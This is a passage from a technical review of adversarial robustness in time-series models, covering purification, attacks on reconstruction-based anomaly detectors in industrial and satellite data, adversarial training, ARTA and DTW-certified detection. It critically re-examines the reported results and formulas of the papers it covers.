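Falsified grid measurements can be much harder to repair than these. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from the measurements and look for large residuals. Cheng and colleagues explain that a false data injection attack corrupts the estimate without triggering this check. In a linear model of the grid, the attacker can do so by adding a change that a shift to another valid state would also produce. Projecting the measurements onto the subspace of valid measurements removes none of this change, because it lies entirely inside that subspace. To recover the true values, a reconstruction model would need further information, such as how quickly the state normally changes or readings from unaffected sensors.

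Delay matters in this application because a new measurement arrives every 33 milliseconds. With 40 sensors, a low-pass filter took less than 1 millisecond per measurement and singular value decomposition took 12 milliseconds. With 120 sensors, singular value decomposition took 45 milliseconds, too slow to keep up. Cheng and colleagues state that their diffusion method is fast enough for real-time use.

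### Purification of speech, with adaptive attacks

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include adaptive attacks. A speaker verification system decides whether a voice recording comes from the same person as an earlier one. Its usual measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers.

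One experiment tested AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, with and without its reverse process, which removes the added noise. The complete method lowered the equal error rate under attack from 69.35 to 3.85 per cent. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05 per cent in about a tenth of the time. The noise therefore provides almost all of the protection against an attack that ignores the defence.

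This led Bai and colleagues to replace the diffusion model with a network that predicts helpful noise for each recording. The network trains on attacked speech and learns to keep the speaker recognisable to a fixed verification system. Their main version, PnP-Diff, mixes the predicted noise with the recording in the same proportions as a diffusion model's forward step. PnP-Diff-2 uses a stronger mixture, and PnP-Gaussian simply adds the noise.

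The table compares these methods with plain Gaussian noise and neural codecs. A neural codec is an autoencoder that compresses sound for storage or transmission, so using one is quite a direct test of repair by reconstruction. Error rates are percentages, and both attacks use 50 gradient steps.

| Purifier | No attack | Attack on verifier alone | Adaptive attack | Time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
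| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 6 ms |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 50 ms |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 14 ms |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14 ms |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 14 ms |
| DAC codec | 1.70 | 18.85 | not tested | 17 ms |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 2.50 | 9.85 | not tested | 18 ms |

The codecs removed much less of the attack than plain noise did. DAC hardly affected genuine speakers, but it left more of the attack in place than the other codecs did. A codec that reproduces fine detail faithfully will probably also reproduce part of a small perturbation.

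When the attacker takes the defence into account, the error rate rises to 41.60 per cent with plain Gaussian noise but only to 10.40 per cent with AudioPure. This suggests that AudioPure's reverse process can matter a great deal, although Bai and colleagues conclude that it is largely unnecessary because the two defences appear equivalent under the ordinary attack. The reverse process may instead merely make useful gradients harder to compute. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the random noise when they describe the adaptive attack, so a stronger attack might raise these error rates further.

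The repaired recordings are further from the clean speech than the attacked ones. The clean speech is 34.7 dB stronger than the distortion in an attacked recording but only 12.5 dB stronger after AudioPure, so the repaired recording contains roughly 170 times as much distortion energy. The verifier tolerates this distortion because it was not designed to mislead the verifier, but other programs may not. A speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 4.7 per cent on the attacked recordings to 8.6 per cent on the repaired ones.

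Bai and colleagues reduced this damage by training a diffusion model to remove their predicted noise again. The ratio improved to 21.1 dB and the word error rate to 5.8 per cent, but protection against an adaptive attack weakened, with an error rate of 20.60 per cent, almost double that of PnP-Diff.

The purifiers can also help detect attacks without using reconstruction error. Bai and colleagues compared the verifier's score before and after purification and flagged a recording if the score changed a lot. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, this caught 94.75 per cent of attacked recordings with AudioPure and 96.60 per cent with PnP-Diff. The method measures only changes that affect the decision, so harmless noise should cause fewer false alarms. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector.

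### Comparison with adversarial training and augmentation

Adversarial training and augmentation change the classifier or forecaster, so they need no separate repair model. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) compared the two on the 128 data sets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of single-channel series for classification.

Han's augmentation methods add noise, set some readings to zero or smooth the series before it reaches the network. Used alone, each method lowered accuracy on clean data from 82.3 per cent to between 75.2 and 81.3 per cent. The best defence was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks with different augmentations and one without. The table gives accuracy in per cent; attacks could change each reading by at most 0.1.

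| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Augmentation ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 82.3 | 80.7 | 83.9 |
| Fast gradient sign | 48.6 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| Basic iterative method | 45.3 | 57.7 | 54.3 |
| Projected gradient descent | 43.7 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Training time, relative | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |

The ensemble is more accurate than adversarial training in every row except the basic iterative method, an attack similar to projected gradient descent. It also takes less than a third as long to train. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble of ordinary networks, so some of the advantage may come from averaging six networks. Random augmentation also disrupts the attacker's gradients, as DiffPure's noise does, and an attacker can try to average that effect out.

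These gains of roughly 10 points look small beside the gain from diffusion purification of grid data, which raised F1 from 38.1 to 92.8 per cent under projected gradient descent. But Han attacked the defended networks, whereas Cheng and colleagues attacked a classifier without its purifier. The speech experiment shows how much this difference can matter, at least for plain noise.

For forecasting, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report that adversarial training and a related hardening of the network's weights reduced the root mean squared error by 72 per cent on household electricity data and by 95 per cent when predicting how long hard disks would last. These percentages depend on how much damage the attack did, so they can't be compared directly with the repair results from Milan. But they suggest that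 adversarial training can work better than it did in the Milan study.

The defences also differ in when they need extra computation. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation to set up but adds no delay in operation, while Han's ensemble runs six networks for every series. A purifier delays every input, whether or not it has been attacked. This hardly matters for hourly call volumes, but it does for a sensor that reports every 33 milliseconds. However, engineers can place a purifier in front of a forecaster or classifier they cannot retrain, for instance because another company supplies it.

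## Experiments with adversarial perturbations of the detector

In the repair experiments, attackers tried to cause a wrong forecast or classification. An attacker can also target the detector, so that it raises alarms about healthy machines or misses a real fault.

### False alarms and missed anomalies

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two attacks on the detector. An availability attack raises the reconstruction error of a normal window above the threshold to cause a false alarm, while an evasion attack lowers the error of an abnormal window below the threshold to hide the anomaly. Both attacks can follow the gradient of this error, in opposite directions.

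In the six-point example, the faulty window (0, 3, 11, 6, 3, 0) has an error of 2.5, and the threshold is 0.9. Suppose an attacker can change each reading by at most 1. They can change the faulty window to (0, 4, 10, 7, 4, 0), which lowers the error to 0.77 and avoids an alarm. Within the same limit, they can also cause a false alarm by changing the clean window (0, 3, 6, 6, 3, 0), which has an error of zero, to (1, 4, 5, 7, 2, 1), which has an error of 1.

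After the false-alarm attack, the model still returns the clean window exactly, because the perturbation lies entirely outside its learned range. The evasion attack makes the repair worse, raising the model's estimate of the height from 4 to 4.2, when the true height is 3.

Missed anomalies are harder to count than false alarms. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* points out that a small change can disguise a network attack and leave it harmful, whereas a large change may turn it into normal traffic that does no damage. A detector is right not to flag the harmless traffic. Falsified sensor readings don't raise this problem, because the machine stays faulty however normal its readings look.

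An attacker may need to control only a few sensors. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) found that altering 4 of the 82 sensors in a water distribution system cut a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

### Attacks on published detectors

Tariq and colleagues attacked three detectors using the fast gradient sign method and 40 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They computed the surrogate attacks on simpler models of a similar kind.

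One target was MTAD-GAT, a graph neural network that both forecasts and reconstructs the series. The table gives its F1.

| Attack | Mars rover (MSL) | Satellite (SMAP) | Servers (SMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| Fast gradient sign, weights known | 0.719 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| Projected gradient descent, weights known | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.665 |
| Fast gradient sign, surrogate | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
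| Projected gradient descent, surrogate | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.749 |

With projected gradient descent, the surrogate attacks did 66 to 85 per cent as much damage as attacks using the real weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, at least if the attacker has suitable data to train a surrogate. Tariq and colleagues assumed that such data were public or that the attacker could obtain them by probing.

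The F1 of 0.665 under attack on the server data may overstate the detector's performance. Its F1 of 0.999 without an attack suggests point adjustment, because no detector in the comparison by Kim and colleagues had an unadjusted F1 above 0.53 on these data. With adjustment, random anomaly scores reached an F1 of 0.804 in the same comparison.

It is also unclear which kind of error the attack caused on the rover data. The main text attributes the lower F1 to many false alarms, while the appendix describes fewer alarms and more missed anomalies. The attack was untargeted and raised the model's loss on every window, normal or anomalous, which should cause false alarms and make real anomalies easier to find. If the detector did miss more of them, something else must have changed, perhaps a threshold recalculated from the attacked scores. On the server data, the appendix reports false alarms,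 as expected.

MSCRED, which reconstructs matrices of the relations between channels, appears to have fared worse. Its F1 on artificial data fell from 0.890 to 0.492. According to the text, its anomaly score under attack was always above the threshold, so it flagged everything. That does not fit the published precision of 0.485 and recall of 0.500. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of anomalies, which is about 1 per cent in these data, so its F1 would be about 0.02.

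The scores do fit a detector that flags nothing, if they are macro-averages. Macro-averaging computes each measure once for the anomalies and once for the normal readings, then takes the mean. Let $q$ be the share of normal readings. A silent detector has a precision of $q$ and a recall of 1 on normal readings, and zero for both on anomalies, so the averages are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q}{2}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad F_1 = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

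With $q = 0.97$, these are 0.485, 0.500 and 0.492, exactly the published figures. If the detector flagged everything, the averaged precision would be close to 0.01.

The F1 of 0.890 without an attack matches the original MSCRED study and seems to be an ordinary F1 score, so the fall to 0.492 probably compares two different measures. On the ordinary measure, the attacked detector would score about 0.02 if it flagged everything and 0 if it flagged nothing. It is useless in both cases, but an operator would get constant alarms in the first and none in the second. The published plots of the anomaly score show constant alarms, and they are more direct evidence than the table.

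Tariq and colleagues observed that under attack, MSCRED's score was higher overall but followed much the same pattern during anomalies as in normal periods. Raising the threshold would therefore not have separated the two.

The type of limit on the perturbation made a large difference. Attacks that limited its Euclidean length left MSCRED's score almost unchanged. Tariq and colleagues suggest that such attacks are harder to optimise, but the size of the limit may also matter. In a window of 3,000 values, changing each by 0.1 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 5.5. If the Euclidean limit was also 0.1, the perturbation was about 55 times smaller than that. Resistance to an attack with a nominal limit of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of distance was used.

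The third target was a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor a satellite. It forecasts readings instead of reconstructing them, so the results are only indirect evidence about autoencoders. Projected gradient descent multiplied its prediction error by 5 to 42 across ten subsystems, and surrogate attacks multiplied it by 2 to 26. The error stayed above the threshold throughout, so an attacker could cause false alarms at will. The published F1 of 0.50 for every subsystem has the same problem as the MSCRED scores, since only 1 per cent of these data are anomalous. After Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness, the developers reproduced it on the deployed system, which was offline when the study appeared.

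### The Approximate Projection Autoencoder

Goodge and colleagues tested only whether they could hide anomalies, by disguising the attacks on the plants in the SWaT and WADI data as normal operation. One of their adversarial attacks adds random changes and keeps those that lower the reconstruction error. The other uses the gradient to lower that error. Both made the autoencoder miss anomalies, and the gradient attack was more effective.

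Their defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder, changes how the model computes its score after training. The encoder first produces a code $z_0$ in the usual way. Gradient descent then adjusts the code to bring the decoder's output closer to the received window:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \alpha\nabla_z\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z_k)\|^2$$

This resembles the code search in MAD-GAN and TAnoGAN, except that it starts from the encoder's estimate rather than a random code. The aim is to approach the nearest point of the learned range, where the projection bound applies.

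The search helps the defence by reducing the reconstruction errors of clean windows, which allows a lower threshold. This can outweigh its drawback, which is that it can only lower the error of an attacked window, as the attacker wants. Suppose an anomaly lies at a distance of 4 from the learned range, but an inaccurate encoder gives it an error of 9 and gives clean windows errors of up to 3.2. The threshold then has to be at least 3.2, and an attacker who moves the anomaly by 1 might reduce its error to 3 and escape. With exact projection, the attacked anomaly still has an error of at least 3, but clean windows may now have errors of only 1, so a threshold of 1.5 catches it.

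The search should help more directly against false alarms. If a small perturbation makes the encoder produce a bad code for a normal window, the search can find a good one. Goodge and colleagues did not test this case.

*Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes the method's other component as a normalisation that allows for different reconstruction errors across features. It divides each feature's error $J_i$ by its typical value, the median $\tilde{J}_i$, plus a small constant $c$ that prevents division by zero:

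$$\hat{J}_i = \frac{J_i}{c+\tilde{J}_i}$$

Suppose a detector adds the reconstruction errors of an erratic flow meter, usually 4, and a steady level sensor, usually 0.01. A fault raises the level sensor's error to 0.5. Without normalisation, the total rises from 4.01 to 4.5, and the attacker can cancel the increase by making the flow meter slightly easier to reconstruct. If each error is normalised by dividing it by its usual value, the total rises from 2 to 51, and even a perfectly reconstructed flow meter would lower it by only 1. An attacker who can alter the level sensor itself could still hide the fault, so normalisation alone may not make the detector robust.

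Goodge and colleagues found that the two changes together made the autoencoder more accurate on both SWaT and WADI, with or without an attack. They also compared the method with PCA, a one-class support vector machine, DAGMM and MAD-GAN. Tariq and colleagues object that several of these baselines scored far below their originally published results on the same data. This weakens the claim that the method is more accurate than the baselines, but it does not affect the comparison of the same autoencoder with and without the defence.

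The defence also adds computation for every window, because each step of the search runs the decoder and computes its gradient. A convincing test would need an adaptive attacker, since perturbations computed only on the ordinary encoder may exploit weaknesses that the search removes.

### Training on perturbed normal data

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) argue in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that a detector with no anomalies to train on can still be trained adversarially, by perturbing normal training data and teaching the model to keep treating them as normal. ARAE, described earlier, works this way. Goodge and colleagues, by contrast, considered adversarial training inapplicable because it needs labels.

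Adversarial training prepares a detector mainly for attacks that cause false alarms. In image tests where the attacker perturbed only anomalies, Lo and colleagues found that an undefended model had a better average AUC-ROC than the adversarially trained ones, which they attribute to the trained models overfitting to perturbed normal data. When the attacker perturbed both normal and anomalous images, adversarial training helped considerably. They therefore regard tests that perturb only anomalies, such as those of Goodge and colleagues, as incomplete.

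An experiment on a simulated water system shows a similar weakness when an attacker tries to hide anomalies. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, trained three copies of an autoencoder on a simulated year of normal operation. The first used the ordinary loss, the second used the ARAE loss, and the third learned to keep its code stable when random noise was added, which takes less computation. The attacker then tried to hide 407 samples taken while the simulated plant was under attack.

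The table gives the percentage of samples that the attacker failed to hide. The last two columns give the average Euclidean size of the change needed, divided by the number of features available and multiplied by 1,000.

| Features the attacker can change | Not hidden: ordinary | Not hidden: adversarial | Not hidden: noise | Size: ordinary | Size: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (all) | 22.7 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 |
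| 37 | 24.7 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 13 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 39.1 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 61.3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Adversarial training forced the attacker to make larger changes in three of the five cases, but the attacker hid more samples in four of the five. Flatscher and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training is clearly better throughout.

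In the last row, where only one feature was available to the attacker, the average change was practically zero, so the detector had probably missed almost all of the "hidden" samples before the attack. These made up about 39 per cent of the samples for the ordinary autoencoder. The attacker with full access hid about 63 per cent of the samples that this autoencoder would otherwise have detected.

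The failed attacks are not good evidence of robustness either. Flatscher and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, so a solution always exists: an attacker who controls all 51 features could substitute a normal sample. Where the attack failed, the gradient search had got stuck, and a better search might have succeeded.

### ARTA

In *ARTA*, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) focus on faults that affect a few time steps, such as dropouts and spikes. They train an LSTM autoencoder together with a mask generator, a second network that searches for the stretches of the series where a disturbance would raise the anomaly score most.

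The generator outputs a mask $M$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each time step. The mask mixes the window $X$ with a baseline $B$, the mean of each channel over the window:

$$\tilde{X} = X\odot M + (1-M)\odot B$$

Where $M$ is 1, the reading stays as it was, and where $M$ is 0, the channel mean replaces it. If $A$ is the anomaly score, the generator and the detector minimise

$$L_G = -A(\tilde{X}) + \lambda\|M\|_1, \qquad L_D = A(X) + \gamma A(\tilde{X})$$

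The generator is therefore trained to raise the score of the masked window, while the detector is trained to keep the scores of both windows low. Training uses only normal data, and the detector runs without the generator once in use.

The penalty $\lambda\|M\|_1$ is meant to keep disturbances short, but as printed it has the wrong sign, because it is smallest when $M$ is zero everywhere, which replaces the entire window. The code may penalise $1-M$ instead, which would agree with the finding that removing the penalty led the generator to disturb large parts of the window.

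The same confusion affects the theory. Hojjati and Armanfard assume that the score changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. They prove that if a perturbation moves each reading by at most $\varepsilon$ before masking, the score of the masked window changes by at most $L\varepsilon\|M\|_1$. This bound is small when the mask keeps few readings, because replacing a reading removes its perturbation. The detector uses no mask in operation, so $M = 1$ at every time step and the bound is no better than the initial assumption.

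The detector's loss also favours copying a masked window over repairing it. A denoising autoencoder learns to return the original window, but $A(\tilde{X})$ is the error between the masked window and the detector's reconstruction of it. For example, the clean window (0, 3, 6, 6, 3, 0) has mean 3, so masking its two middle readings gives (0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0). The detector's error would be 3 if it restored the original and zero if it copied the masked window. Training it to copy makes the score stable, but could also teach it to accept a sensor that is stuck at its mean.

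Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA on ten multi-channel collections from TSB-AD and scored it with VUS-PR. ARTA ranked first on seven, including two ties with PCA. On one collection of human activities, it scored 0.35, while FOLD, which models anomalies as a build-up of stress in a system, scored 0.82. Over all ten collections, ARTA and FOLD have almost equal averages, at 0.403 and 0.395, and PCA averages 0.264.

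The ablations make a stronger case for the training method. The table gives averages of the published scores over the ten collections.

| Version | Average VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.403 |
| Convolutional networks instead of LSTMs | 0.392 |
| Zeros instead of channel means | 0.379 |
| Forecasting instead of reconstruction | 0.365 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.302 |
| Masks that do not adapt to the detector | 0.290 |
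| No mask generator | 0.227 |

Without the generator, the model is an ordinary LSTM autoencoder and scores below PCA. Masks that don't respond to the detector account for about a third of the improvement, and the adversarial interaction for the rest. The gain persists with a different architecture, which is unusual among adversarially trained models in this field.

The robustness tests compared ARTA with three other detectors on randomly corrupted test data from three collections. One test replaced between 1 and 20 per cent of values with extreme ones. The other added noise $n_t = 0.5\,n_{t-1}+\epsilon_t$, in which each value depends partly on the previous one, until the noise had a tenth of the signal's power. ARTA lost accuracy more slowly than the others in both tests. The added noise harmed all the methods more than the extreme values did.

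Hojjati and Armanfard compare this noise to the drift of an ageing sensor, but it changes too quickly to resemble drift. With a factor of 0.5, noise values four steps apart have a correlation of only about 0.06. They also did not compute a perturbation against the trained detector in any of these tests, so ARTA's results are evidence of robustness to random corruption but not to an attacker.

### Forecasters trained against undetected perturbations

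An autoencoder can also limit what an attacker can do to another model. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, argue that real attackers are limited less by a fixed perturbation size than by the need to avoid an alarm. They train a forecaster $f$ to withstand any perturbation $a$ that the detector would let through:

$$\min_f\;\max_{a\,\in\,\mathcal{S}}\;\|f(y+a)-y_{\text{future}}\|^2$$

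where $y$ is the series the forecaster should have received and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that do not increase the rate of alarms. This divides the work between the two models. The autoencoder handles perturbations that leave its learned range, and the forecaster has to cope with those that stay inside or close to it. Such perturbations can be very large, as the tenfold wave showed.

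Anand and Pappas first train the forecaster on clean data. They then perturb its inputs step by step in the direction that increases the forecast error, stop when the detector would raise an alarm, and continue training on the perturbed inputs with the correct targets. An attacker who kept searching along the edge of the permitted set might do more damage.

The main experiment forecasts a customer's hourly electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. One detector is a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code, and the other measures how far the readings are from earlier forecasts. A third version limits the size of the perturbation directly, as ordinary adversarial training does. Errors are mean absolute errors in kilowatts.

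| Limit on the attacker | Error on clean data | Size of attack | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Distance from forecasts | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Fixed size | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas conclude that training with the autoencoder gives the most robust forecaster, about 10 per cent better than ordinary adversarial training (last column). But the actual error under attack was highest with the autoencoder, because it let through much larger perturbations. An operator would suffer less than half as much damage with the forecast-based detector. That detector also raised two or three false alarms a year, compared with four or five a month for the autoencoder.

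The paper does not report the forecaster's error under attack before this extra training, so the table does not show how much the training helped. Results for three other series, with the autoencoder as the detector, do show how much it helped.

| Series | Before: clean | Before: attacked | After: clean | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.06922 | 0.01274 | 0.06549 |
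| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

The error under attack fell in all three cases. For river flow, however, the forecaster became much more accurate on clean data, and the increase in error caused by the attack nearly doubled, from 1.44 to 2.75. For births, the attack had almost no effect to begin with. Traffic is the only series for which this increase clearly shrank, by about 8 per cent, and its error on clean data rose slightly. Some of the improvement may come from longer training. A forecaster trained further on clean data would have shown whether it did.

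It is also unclear which data the autoencoder checked. According to the definition, it reconstructs the received readings, but the printed attack procedure applies the check to the forecast. If the program followed that procedure, the results would not show which perturbed inputs an autoencoder would miss.

### Certified detection

All of these defences were tested against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might defeat them. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the detector's decision about a given window. Liu and colleagues developed one for distances measured by dynamic time warping (DTW), which allows for shifts in time. Under Euclidean distance, a slightly delayed copy of a window can be far from the original even if its shape is the same.

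Their method works with any detector that outputs an anomaly score $f(x)$. It makes 1,000 copies of the window, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and replaces the original score with the median score of the noisy copies. The guarantee still holds if a denoiser cleans the copies before the detector scores them.

The certificate uses other percentiles of the same scores. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy scores lies, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every window $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$,

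$$h_{\underline{p}}(x)\le h_p(x')\le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p}=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big), \quad \overline{p}=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This holds because the two sets of noisy copies overlap, which limits how much their score distributions can differ. For the median, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the two limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile is above the alarm threshold, no change of length 0.5 or less can hide the anomaly by bringing the median below the threshold. If the 84th percentile is at or below the threshold, no such change can cause a false alarm. The certified Euclidean radius is the largest $r$ for which such a guarantee holds.

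Liu and colleagues then convert $r$ into a DTW radius. Around each reading of $x$, they construct an envelope from the highest and lowest values within four time steps. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest distance from the reading at step $i$ to the edge of its envelope. With

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2}, \qquad M = \max_i\|\Delta_i\|$$

the published DTW radius is zero unless $r$ is larger than $R$. In that case it is

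$$e = \sqrt{r^2-R^2+M^2}-M$$

For $r = 2$, $R = 1.5$ and $M = 0.5$, this gives $\sqrt{4-2.25+0.25}-0.5$, or about 0.91. If $r$ were 1.5 or less, there would be no guarantee.

The formula overstates the radius that the argument supports. The proof relies on the Keogh lower bound, which is the distance from $x'$ to the envelope and never exceeds the DTW distance. Any series inside the envelope is at most $R$ away from $x$, so by the triangle inequality

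$$\|x'-x\| \le \mathrm{DTW}(x,x')+R$$

A window within a DTW distance of $r-R$ must therefore lie within the Euclidean radius $r$. In the example, this gives a radius of 0.5. The example's values could come from nine readings, each 0.5 from the edge of the envelope. Moving each reading by $2/3$, past that edge, gives a Euclidean distance of 2 but a Keogh bound of only 0.5, so the proof cannot justify 0.91.

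The difference can matter for actual DTW distances too. Suppose a series has 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.1 and end in two zeros, so that $R = 0.71$ and $M = 0.1$. For $r = 0.9$, the published formula gives a radius of 0.47, but the safe radius is 0.19. If the wave is delayed by one step and swings between −0.03 and 0.13, with the first and last readings left at zero, its DTW distance from the original is about 0.21. This is well inside the published radius, but the Euclidean distance is just over 0.9, so the certificate no longer applies.

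Even with the published formula, the method can certify mainly windows whose readings hardly change over a few steps. If all 1,000 noisy scores lie on the same side of the threshold, we can conclude with the stated 99.9 per cent confidence only that at least 99.3 per cent of all possible noisy copies do so. This limits $r$ to about $2.46\sigma$, or 1.23 at the default $\sigma$ of 0.5. A sine wave of height 1 with one cycle per 50-reading window has an $R$ of about 2.8, so its radius is zero.

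This limit also casts doubt on the largest published radii. A DTW radius can't exceed $r$, yet the results for $\sigma = 0.5$ include radii of up to 2.35. Radii that large would require far more than 1,000 samples at the stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, of which only TimesNet reconstructs its input. Between 11 per cent and almost 100 per cent of windows had a radius above zero, depending on the data and the detector. Average radii, including the zeros, ranged from 0.011 to 0.351.

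They also attacked COUTA, one of the other detectors, with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. The table gives F1 with point adjustment for their defence and an earlier one that certifies robustness in Euclidean distance.

| Data | No defence, no attack | No defence | Euclidean certificate | DTW certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
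| Water quality | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW defence has the highest F1 under attack on all four data sets. But the certificate does not explain these results, because the attacks were between 6 and 18 times as large as its average radii for this detector on these data. The certificate also doesn't change any decisions, since the method calculates it from a detector that has already been smoothed. The advantage over the Euclidean defence must come from how the two methods smooth the scores, for instance using the median instead of the mean. On the rover data, the defended detector scored 0.784 under attack and 0.706 in a separate test without one, so differences of this size may partly reflect variation between runs.

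More noise gives larger radii but eventually worsens detection. On UCR-1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 increased COUTA's average radius from 0.177 to 0.541 and lowered F1 from 0.949 to 0.821.

Certified decisions can also be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that they are stable. On credit card data, the method certified 99.86 per cent of COUTA's decisions, but smoothing lowered F1 from 0.192 to 0.003 and AUC-ROC from 0.900 to 0.300, which is worse than guessing.

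The main extra computation at run time comes from scoring 1,000 noisy copies of each window instead of one. A graphics processor can score many copies at once, which may be fast enough for hourly data. Keeping up would be much harder on a small device next to the sensor, and harder still with a detector like the Approximate Projection Autoencoder, which would have to repeat its code search for every copy.
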